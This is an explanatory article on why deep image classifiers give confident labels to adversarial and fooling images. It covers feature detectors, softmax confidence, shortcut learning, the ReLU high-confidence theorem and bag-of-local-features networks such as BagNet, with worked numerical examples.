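# Why adversarial images exploit feature detectors: local matches without a whole object in deep image classifiers

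## What feature detectors are and how an image can fool them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". Since 2012, the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps are called weights. During training, a program runs labelled photographs through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the right label gets a higher score. Researchers often use ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

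Deep image classifiers sometimes give a confident wrong label to a picture in which people see no such object. One explanation involves feature detectors, which are units in the network, or directions (weighted combinations of units), whose activity rises when a particular visual pattern is present. Many of these patterns are local features, which fit in a small part of the image, such as a wheel rim, an eye or a patch of fur. According to this explanation, a picture with enough of a class's local features can get that class's label even if the features do not form an object. Whether the explanation holds depends on how the network computes its detectors and uses their outputs.

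### From pixels to feature detectors

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used colour images of 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 numbers per image. Their networks are called VGG, after their research group at Oxford, and many later experiments use them.

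VGG is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small filters at every position of the image. Each filter is a 3 × 3 table of weights. The network lays the filter over a block of pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight at that place, adds up the products, then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. For example, suppose black is 0 and white is 1 in a greyscale image, and a filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 3 over a block with a black left column and a white right column, 0 over an even grey block, and −3 over a block that runs from white to black. The next step usually replaces negative numbers with zero, so this filter detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and light on the right, and the grid of its outputs is a map of where those edges occur.

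Training sets the filters' weights, and each layer has many filters (64 in VGG's first layer, 512 in its last convolutional layers). The next layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer below, so its detectors respond to patterns of edges, and higher layers respond to combinations of those patterns.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first 3 × 3 layer, it is 3 × 3 pixels. A second-layer unit takes input from a 3 × 3 block of first-layer units, and the outer ones extend its receptive field by one pixel on every side, to 5 × 5. A third layer extends it to 7 × 7. According to *Size Matters* (2021), the receptive field sets an upper limit on the size of pattern that a layer can detect. However, the pixels inside it do not count equally. With two 3 × 3 layers, the central pixel reaches the output by nine routes and a corner pixel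 by only one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved for simplified networks that the region with real influence grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. The influential region therefore becomes a smaller fraction of the receptive field as layers are added. They also found that this region can grow during training.

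Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster. VGG uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Five such steps shrink a 224 × 224 grid to 7 × 7. Each step also discards the exact position of the value it keeps. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, built a tool that traces a unit's activity back to the pixels. They had to store the positions separately because they can't be recovered from the pooled map. Coarse position survives, since a 7 × 7 grid still separates the top left of the image from the bottom right.

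Receptive fields in the upper layers can be larger than the image, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), so their size does not rule out detectors for whole objects.

### Edges, parts and objects

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, give the usual account of what training produces. The first layer detects edges, the second motifs made of edges, the third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. Le (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, traces this idea to Hubel and Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex, which predate these networks.

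For a sample of detectors in an eight-layer network, Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine ImageNet pictures that activated each detector most strongly and marked the part of each picture that caused the response. Detectors in layer 2 responded to corners, and those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 detectors responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 detectors to whole keyboards and dogs in various poses. The nine pictures for one layer-5 detector had little in common, but the marked parts showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

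A feature detector can be a combination of units instead of a single unit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined which pictures most activated units in AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The pictures that most activated a random combination of units looked as closely related to each other as those that most activated a single unit.

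"Combinations of parts" can mean two things. A dog detector might require two eyes above a nose at roughly the right spacing, or it might require only eyes, a nose and fur anywhere in its receptive field. Only the first depends on how the parts are arranged. Zeiler and Fergus noted that deep networks have no explicit mechanism for matching the parts of an object across images, and they tested whether one had emerged anyway. They covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the network's activity changed (lower scores mean more consistent). At layer 5, the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the eyes and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. By layer 7, the gap had almost closed. So the network represents a dog's eye similarly from one dog to the next, but five dogs is a small sample, and a detector that responded to eyes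 regardless of their surroundings could give much the same result.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers with a learned code for its position added. In every layer, each patch then takes in information from all the others through self-attention, in proportions that the network computes from the patches' contents. The network can thus relate distant parts of an image from its first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some components of that layer draw on most of the image, while others stay local. The network can use the arrangement of patches, but whether it does depends on training. The position codes start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between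 patches from data.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

Both kinds of network end in the same way. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and a formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With *K* classes and logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the probability of class *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network's confidence in a label is the probability it assigns to that label. Suppose a classifier has only three classes and receives two images. Image A is a clear photograph of a toaster. Image B shows crumpled foil, which matches all three classes poorly.

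| Class | Logit, image A | Confidence, image A | Logit, image B | Confidence, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 5 | 93.6% | 1 | 93.6% |
| Banana | 2 | 4.7% | −2 | 4.7% |
| Teapot | 1 | 1.7% | −3 | 1.7% |

Every logit for the foil is four points lower, but the confidence is identical because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed classes, which don't include "none of these". A confidence of 94% therefore means that the image matches "toaster" much better than it matches "banana" or "teapot", which can be true even if the image doesn't look much like a toaster.

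A longer list of classes makes high confidence only slightly harder to reach. If 999 other classes all have the same logit, the leading class needs to be about 11.5 points ahead for 99% confidence. Similar classes are the main obstacle, since a feature that raises the logit of one tends to raise the other's. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) suggested this as one possible reason they had trouble producing high-confidence images for particular dog breeds, where an image has to score high for Japanese spaniel, for example, but low for Blenheim spaniel.

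### Four kinds of test image

Researchers have used several kinds of images to expose these errors, and most of them are called "adversarial". They involve different changes, so researchers can learn different things from them.

A fooling image is one that researchers synthesise to get a high class score for an object that people do not recognise in it. Nguyen and colleagues introduced the term for images they evolved by repeated mutation and selection. Some of these images reached 99.99% confidence.

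An adversarial perturbation is a change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice but alters the network's label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first reporting the effect. They took a photograph that the network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. The search succeeded on every image they tried. In their AlexNet examples, all of which were changed to the label "ostrich", the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. In tests on handwritten digits, some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training examples.

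An adversarial patch is a visible region that someone adds to a scene to fool a classifier. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) pasted a patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels to raise the probability of "toaster". They then printed it as a sticker. A VGG network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% once the sticker lay beside the fruit. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, with all its parts in the right places, and it worked much less well than the patch. Because only the patch was optimised, this comparison doesn't show how much the arrangement of parts matters. Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch works because each training image carries one label even when it shows several things, so networks learn to pick out the most salient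 item.

A rearranged image keeps an object's local features but changes their layout. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) showed such images to people and networks in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. Disrupting the global shape (the layout or outline of the whole object) reduced human accuracy to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for the ordinary shapes. When the researchers altered the local contours but kept the global shape, the networks failed and people had no difficulty. Of the four kinds, rearranged images test the role of arrangement most directly, because they vary the layout while keeping the parts roughly constant. Moving the parts can still create new edges, however.

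### The claim, and what would count against it

The account in terms of feature detectors makes three assertions:

1. Local features are sufficient for high confidence, without a whole object.
2. The arrangement of those features has only a weak effect on the label.
3. This is why adversarial images work.

A network can detect an object from its parts alone and still be sensitive to how those parts are arranged. For example, it might label a heap of wheel rims as a car with high confidence, yet give a lower car score to a car with its wheels on the roof than to a normal one.

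The claim that local features are enough for a confident classification would be in doubt if pictures full of a class's features, but without its global shape, usually got low confidence, or if people could recognise the objects in supposed fooling images. Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved also pose a difficulty because they look like television static. If such an image contains none of a class's features in any ordinary sense, its high score is evidence of a fault in the network, but not evidence that the network accepts local features without a whole object.

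The strongest evidence against the claim that arrangement has only a weak effect would be a large drop in confidence after moving intact parts to the wrong places, larger than the new edges could explain. A network that reliably distinguished two objects made of the same pieces would also be evidence against it. Some contrary evidence predates the tests by Baker and colleagues, who cite experiments by Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck in which networks classified about 40% of object silhouettes correctly. A silhouette has no surface texture, so the networks must have used some kind of shape. They may have used local shape, such as the contour of an ear, rather than the shape of the whole object, and the 40% figure doesn't show which.

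The explanatory assertion is the most open to doubt, especially for perturbations. Baker and colleagues reason that a perturbation leaves global shape untouched, so if the label changes, the network was probably not using global shape. But a network could give some weight to global shape and still change its label when other evidence outweighs it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer a rival explanation that does not involve parts or objects. They argue that the main cause is the networks' linear nature. An early result of Szegedy and colleagues fits that view. They found adversarial perturbations for plain linear classifiers of handwritten digits, which have no convolutional filters, pooling or hierarchy of detectors. An average change of 0.062 reduced one of these classifiers to zero accuracy, close to the 0.058 needed for a network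 with two hidden layers. However, those changes are about ten times as large as the ones that fooled AlexNet, and results for digits may not carry over to photographs. If perturbations of photographs also work without acting on detectors for recognisable local features, the feature-detector account would cover fooling images and perhaps patches, but perturbations would need a different explanation.

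## Why neither the arithmetic nor the training requires a whole object

If a network scores each part of an image separately and averages the scores, the arrangement of the parts cannot affect the label. Many ordinary classifiers end in a similar step. Other parts of their design let them learn to use arrangement, but the usual training method does little to encourage this.

### Averaging local evidence

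Global average pooling replaces each feature detector's map in the last convolutional layer with the map's average value. *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* (2022) lists GoogLeNet and ResNet, two widely used families of convolutional network, among the networks that do this. The logits are then weighted sums of the averages.

Let the maps have *N* positions, and let *h*ᵢ be the list of detector outputs at position *i*. For each class *k*, the network has a list of weights *w*ₖ, with one weight per detector, and a constant *b*ₖ. The logit is

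$$z_k = w_k \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\right) + b_k$$

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Weighting an average gives the same result as averaging the weighted values, so

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(w_k \cdot h_i\right) + b_k$$

Each term *w*ₖ · *h*ᵢ is the evidence for class *k* at one position. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used these terms to draw class activation maps, which show where in a picture the evidence for a class lies.

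An average does not depend on the order of its terms. So if the detectors at each position respond only to their own patch of the image, and the patches don't overlap, moving intact patches around leaves every logit unchanged. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks close to this ideal, called BagNets, by replacing many of a ResNet's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. They pointed out that if a network simply adds up local evidence, an image of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

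For example, suppose there are 100 positions and each wheel covers 10 of them. The evidence for "bicycle" is 8 at each wheel position, 3 at each frame position, 2 at each saddle position and 0 elsewhere. The constant is 0, and the only other class has a logit of 0.

| Image | Wheel positions | Frame positions | Saddle positions | "Bicycle" logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bicycle | 20 | 15 | 5 | 2.15 | 90% |
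| The same parts, scrambled | 20 | 15 | 5 | 2.15 | 90% |
| One loose wheel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Three loose wheels | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 92% |
| Five loose wheels | 50 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 98% |

The photograph's logit is (20 × 8 + 15 × 3 + 5 × 2) / 100 = 2.15, and the logit of the five wheels is 50 × 8 / 100 = 4. Each part adds the same amount whatever else is in the picture. The saddle, for example, adds 0.1 whether it sits on a frame or lies beside a pile of wheels. If the network took the largest value in each map instead of the average, extra wheels would add nothing, but the arrangement of the parts would still not affect the logit.

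A rival class that shares features keeps the confidence down, as with similar dog breeds. Suppose the rival is "unicycle", with evidence of 7 at each wheel position and 0 elsewhere. The five loose wheels then score 4.0 for "bicycle" and 3.5 for "unicycle", which gives "bicycle" a confidence of 62%. The photograph scores 2.15 and 1.4, which gives "bicycle" 68%, so the wheels no longer get a higher confidence than the photograph.

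### How a network could check arrangement

The bicycle example assumes that the detector outputs at each position describe only one patch, which isn't true in most deep networks. Receptive fields in the upper layers can cover the whole image, so moving a wheel can change the detector outputs at many positions before the network averages them. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) derives the same averaging formula and acknowledges this problem. It treats the positions as independent only as a working assumption, since overlapping receptive fields in convolutional networks and self-attention in vision transformers make them depend on one another.

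A single filter can detect a simple arrangement of parts. Suppose a layer receives one map of wheels and one of frames, with 1 where the part is present and 0 elsewhere. The filter adds the wheel value on its left, the frame value in its centre and the wheel value on its right, then subtracts 2, and the next step turns negative results into zero. The output is 1 for a frame between two wheels and 0 if any of the three is missing. Without the subtraction, the two wheels alone would give 2. Training sets the constant as well as the weights, so a convolutional network can learn either version.

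AlexNet and VGG can also use position because they pass their last maps to fully connected layers instead of averaging them. Each unit in the first of these layers has a separate weight for every detector at every position. VGG has 512 detectors on a 7 × 7 grid, so each unit has 25,088 weights. A wheel at the bottom left can therefore affect a unit's output differently from a wheel at the top right.

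However, a network can use position without checking arrangement. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the objects' locations instead of their shapes, so it did well on new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer went with the class. Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this particular error.

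### What lowers the training loss

Training reduces a number called the loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy. For one image, it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the network's confidence in the correct label. If the network labels a photograph of a bicycle "bicycle" with 90% confidence, the loss is 0.11. At 50% confidence, it is 0.69.

This formula has no term for parts or their layout. Any feature that raises the correct logit relative to the others lowers the loss. Two networks that produce the same logits for every training photograph have the same loss, even if one would give a heap of wheels a high bicycle score and the other would give it a low one. To separate them, the training set would need pictures of loose wheels with some label other than "bicycle", but ImageNet has no "none of these" class for scrambled objects. The standard test images come from the same source as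 the training images, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the difference either.

Training can produce a classifier that relies on local features only if those features separate the dataset's classes well. They do on ImageNet, where the top five predictions of a BagNet with 33 × 33 pixel patches included the correct label for about 87.6% of images.

The training signal from cross-entropy also weakens as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. The slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the class, so the slope is one-fiftieth as steep at 99% confidence as at 50%. If wheel rims alone bring most bicycle photographs to 99%, a filter that checks the position of the frame can lower the loss only slightly, and training adjusts its weights slowly. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy encourages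 networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a rule that works on standard test images but fails under other conditions. A network may classify cows by the grass around them and fail on a cow at the beach. Another network, which detected pneumonia in X-rays, did much worse on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token on the scan. Geirhos and colleagues argue that object recognition has the same weakness. Discriminative training selects any feature that reliably separates the classes in the dataset, without modelling how a real object combines that feature with others. They also doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, since the same associations persist in them.

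Calling something a shortcut does not explain why a network learned it. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no common formal definition of a shortcut. Some define shortcuts by high accuracy on ordinary test images, and others by vulnerability to adversarial changes.

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when the training set does include counterexamples. They added 9,000 of their evolved fooling images to ImageNet as a 1,001st class, trained a new network, and evolved more images to fool it. The network's median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. With handwritten digits, the same method failed even after 15 rounds of retraining.

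The success on ImageNet supports the view that missing counterexamples are part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the new network had learned to detect whole objects. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on a website with the same kind of image-generating program, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had apparently learned another shortcut, the general look of the program's output.

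### Which predictive features a network learns

A photograph of a bicycle contains both local features and an arrangement of those features, and either may predict the label. Researchers have used artificial data to study which a network learns to use when both are predictive.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. They then trained a linear classifier to recover each property from the activity in the network's upper layers. Colour was always easier to recover than shape, and shape was always easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. In some layers, training made the weaker property harder to recover than it was before training, although both properties predicted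 the label equally well.

The advantage of shape over texture counts against the idea that networks always prefer texture. But it doesn't show that they prefer global shape, because a network might tell a triangle from a square by a single corner. The method also measures what information a network contains, which may differ from what determines its labels.

Hermann and Lampinen directly tested which features a network relies on, using lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could detect. The other half carried a hard feature based on "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input alone reveals the result. A five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

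Like the hard feature, arrangement is a relation between parts that no single part contains. But it may be easier to detect than this comparison suggests. Once a network has detectors for wheels and frames, the filter described earlier can find a frame between two wheels with one weighted sum and a threshold.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one test, each image showed a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave information about the class. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on it more than a statistically ideal classifier would, even if the square was more predictive. In another test, networks classified birds against backgrounds that often matched the type of bird. When the two conflicted,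 accuracy rose if the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches of the background. Textures and repeated parts can also cover much of an image, so they may have the same advantage.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for a simplified network. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the availabilities of two features, represented as scale factors on the input, and let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be numbers that rise with their predictivities. The network is biased towards the more available feature when

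$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

For equally predictive features, this is true whenever their availabilities differ. The network can also favour a less predictive feature. With *a*₁ = 3 and *μ*₁ = 1 against *a*₂ = 1 and *μ*₂ = 2, the result is (9 − 4) × 2 = 10, so the network favours feature 1. A linear network has no such bias. The proof assumes a very wide, fully connected network with one hidden layer and features that vary little within each class, and it replaces part of the network's formula with a quadratic approximation. It therefore gives reason to expect the bias in image classifiers but doesn't prove they have it. Predictivity and availability may also be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available, by the paper's own measure, as its correlation with the label increased.

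All these biases favour features that are easy to learn, but easy features are not necessarily local. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks in which texture determines the class. The networks learned a few low-frequency cues (gradual variations across the image), although a larger number of fine-grained cues predicted the label better. A gradual variation can extend across the whole picture, so a bias towards simplicity does not by itself predict a preference for local features such as wheel rims or patches of fur.

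It is also unclear how fixed such biases are. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Using larger networks or training on adversarial examples did not change this. The 2026 work used the same task with an approach that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and found networks that responded to the photograph.

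*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) proposes a condition for moving from a simple feature to a complex one. It treats learning as compressing the labels into a message that contains a description of the rule and a list of corrections where the rule is wrong. A more complex rule is worthwhile only if it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the description.

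Suppose checking arrangement would save an average of 0.01 bits per image. Over 1.3 million images, it would save 13,000 bits, so the extra rule would be worthwhile if it took fewer bits than that to describe. Over 10,000 images, it would save only 100 bits. On this view, more data makes checking arrangement more worthwhile if it improves predictions on the training classes at all. If local features already separate those classes perfectly, more data of the same kind makes no difference. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly synthetic benchmark, but applying the theory to the arrangement of object parts is an extrapolation.

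### Confidence far from the training images

The arguments about shortcuts do not obviously cover fooling images without recognisable local features. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was broader. A discriminative classifier models *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of label *y* given image *x*, but not *p*(*x*), the probability of encountering that image. It still has to divide all possible images among its classes.

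With 150,528 pixel values and 256 levels for each, there are about 10 to the power of 362,500 possible images, compared with 1.3 million training photographs. Most of the space that belongs to a class is therefore far from any example of it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an image in that space, far from the boundary with other classes, can get high confidence without resembling the training photographs. It needs only the features that distinguish the class, not the others that its members normally have.

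A generative classifier models the joint probability *p*(*x*, *y*), which equals *p*(*y*|*x*) × *p*(*x*), so it could lower its confidence for an image with a low *p*(*x*). Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not scale to it. Later tests had mixed results.

The size of a class's region doesn't determine how confident the classifier is inside it. A classifier with 1,000 classes could give every class the same logit on any unfamiliar image, and so 0.1% confidence each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks cannot do this everywhere. ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

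Their proof takes an input *x* and multiplies all its pixel values by a growing number *α*. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided, convex regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the growing input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class *k* is

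$$z_k = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ no longer change. The class with the largest *v*ₖ · *x* pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to *α*. If its lead over a single rival is 0.5*α* − 1, for example, its confidence is 50% at *α* = 2, 98% at *α* = 10 and 99.99% at *α* = 20. The confidence approaches 100% as *α* increases.

The theorem applies to fully connected and convolutional networks, including ResNets, that use ReLU or a close variant with max or average pooling. It requires that no two classes have the same *v*ₖ within a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak, and it may fail for a negligible set of inputs. It does not cover standard vision transformers because self-attention does not reduce to fixed weighted sums within regions.

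A more serious limitation is that *α* must be free to grow indefinitely. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images. In experiments, they looked for the smallest *α* that, when used to scale random noise, produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on small colour images. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when they brought the values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the inputs for each network still got more than 95% confidence.

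Noise without this scaling had a weaker effect. On smoothed noise images, average confidence was 46% for the digit network and 83% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 99% and 95% on real test images. High confidence on unfamiliar images is therefore easy to produce deliberately, but not every unfamiliar image produces it.

A classifier with a softmax output can still have low confidence on inputs far from its training data. Hein and colleagues compared ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink as the input moves away from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero and the confidence is spread almost evenly across the classes. This would not test whether an object's parts are arranged correctly, though, because the distance is measured pixel by pixel,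 and a normal bicycle in a new position could also be far from every example.

The theorem may help explain the evolved images that look like television static, because it shows how confidence can become extreme without any recognisable part of an object. It does not explain why the picture of five loose wheels in the bicycle example scores highly. That picture has ordinary pixel values and real local features, and its score is high because the classifier adds up local evidence.

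### What the theory leaves open

These arguments do not prove that trained image classifiers ignore how parts are arranged. Cross-entropy does not penalise a network for using the arrangement, and using it can lower the loss when two classes share parts, as bicycles and unicycles do. A network with large receptive fields could then learn to check the arrangement. How often this happens depends on the images, the classes and the course of training, so only experiments on trained networks can measure it.

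Some of those experiments go against the simple additive account. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that, averaged over the ImageNet classes, networks kept only 24% of their original accuracy when photographs were cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces shuffled, compared with 62% after a filter had smoothed away texture. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have repeating patterns, were among the classes that depended unusually little on the intact picture. A network that only added up evidence from small patches should lose little from shuffling, apart from the effects of cutting through features and creating new edges. Those effects could be large here, since the pieces of a 224-pixel image would be only about 37 pixels wide, and the paper treats the shuffle as a way to suppress local shape.

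## Classifiers built to ignore the arrangement of parts

Researchers have also tested how much the arrangement of parts matters by building classifiers that cannot use it and measuring how many photographs they still label correctly. They did this first with hand-designed features and later with deep networks.

### Bags of visual words

Before deep learning, many image classifiers used a "bag of visual words". The name comes from programs that classify documents by counting words and ignoring their order. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) describes a program that collects small patches from the training images and groups similar ones into clusters, each of which is a visual word. The program then assigns every patch of a new image to the nearest cluster. Finally, it counts how often each word occurs and passes the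 counts to a classifier. A large system might have 100,000 visual words and take 5,000 patches from an image, so at least 95% of the image's counts are zero.

The counts do not record where the patches were. The patch descriptions do keep some of the arrangement within each patch. SIFT, the most popular description, divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid and records the strength of edges in eight directions in each cell. A variant called spatial pyramid matching also records roughly where the words occur, by counting them separately in each quarter of the image and in quarters of those quarters.

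According to Brendel and Bethge, the best methods in this family placed the correct label among their five highest-scoring classes for 75% of ImageNet images (75% top-5 accuracy).

### How a BagNet works

BagNets, the modified ResNets introduced earlier, keep the idea of pooling local evidence but learn the features by ordinary network training. Brendel and Bethge started with ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. The remaining 3 × 3 filters set the size of the receptive field, since each adds one step of its input grid on every side. These steps get longer as the network shrinks its grid: neighbouring positions are at first 1 pixel apart, then 2, 4 and 8. Five 3 × 3 filters, at steps of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, give a receptive field with a width of

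$$1 + 2 \times (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 33 \text{ pixels}$$

Without the last of these filters, the receptive field is 17 pixels wide, and without the last two it is 9. The three BagNets use these two widths and the width with all the filters. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), which adapted the design to find tiny objects in large images, also set the size of the receptive field by changing the number of 3 × 3 filters.

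A BagNet classifies an image as follows:

1. It computes 2,048 feature values for each patch.
2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns these values into evidence for each of the 1,000 classes.
3. The network averages each class's evidence over all the patches to get the logits.

Brendel and Bethge explain in *bag of local features models* that limiting a network's receptive field has the same effect as splitting the image into patches, so the image doesn't have to be cut up beforehand. A 33 × 33 patch covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. The network can still use the arrangement of features inside a patch, such as an eye and a beak if the bird is small, but it cannot use the position of one patch relative to another.

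With 17-pixel patches, top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's, compared with 87.6% for 33-pixel patches. Brendel and Bethge also tried setting the evidence from each patch to 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original. So BagNet-33 needs little more than a count of the patches that favour each class, which makes it quite close to the older method.

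### What the patches contain

The logit is an average over patches, so each patch's contribution is known exactly. Brendel and Bethge searched ImageNet's validation images, which were not used for training, for the patches that gave the most evidence for each of several classes. They searched separately among images that belonged to the class and images that did not.

Some of the strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, was fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera, so fingers predict the label well in this dataset. The network identified book jackets mainly by their text, and text on T-shirts and websites also counted as evidence for that class. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. For "groom", the main evidence was the place where a suit meets the neck, which also appears in images from many other classes.

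These patches show how a picture without a fish could get a high score for "tench". However, they are the most extreme patches from many images, and a single patch has little influence on the average. In ten randomly chosen images, most of the evidence lay on the objects, often at their edges or on an animal's eyes or legs. The BagNets mostly ignored backgrounds, such as a forest behind a deer.

BagNet-33 and VGG-16, a VGG network with 16 weighted layers, also made some of the same mistakes. Both mislabelled a picture of a cleaver with pieces of green cucumber. BagNet-33's evidence for "Granny Smith" came from the edges of the cucumber, which looked like those of an apple. Both also misclassified a miniskirt with large letters on it, which BagNet-33 labelled a book jacket. The patches explain BagNet-33's errors, but VGG-16 may have made them for other reasons.

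### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

In the simplest of several comparisons between BagNets and ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge correlated the BagNets' logits with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels, respectively. Brendel and Bethge call this only a first hint, because the correlation does not show how either network arrived at its logits. Both networks learned from the same labels, so their logits would be correlated even if VGG-16 checked the arrangement of parts and the BagNet did not.

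To test which parts of an image matter, they also divided each image into 784 squares of 8 × 8 pixels and covered the 100 that a heatmap ranked as most important. Some heatmaps came from BagNets and others from attribution methods, which estimate each pixel's importance from the workings of the tested network itself. DeepLIFT was the most effective of the four attribution methods. The table gives the average probability that the network still assigned to the class it had originally favoured.

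| Network tested | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

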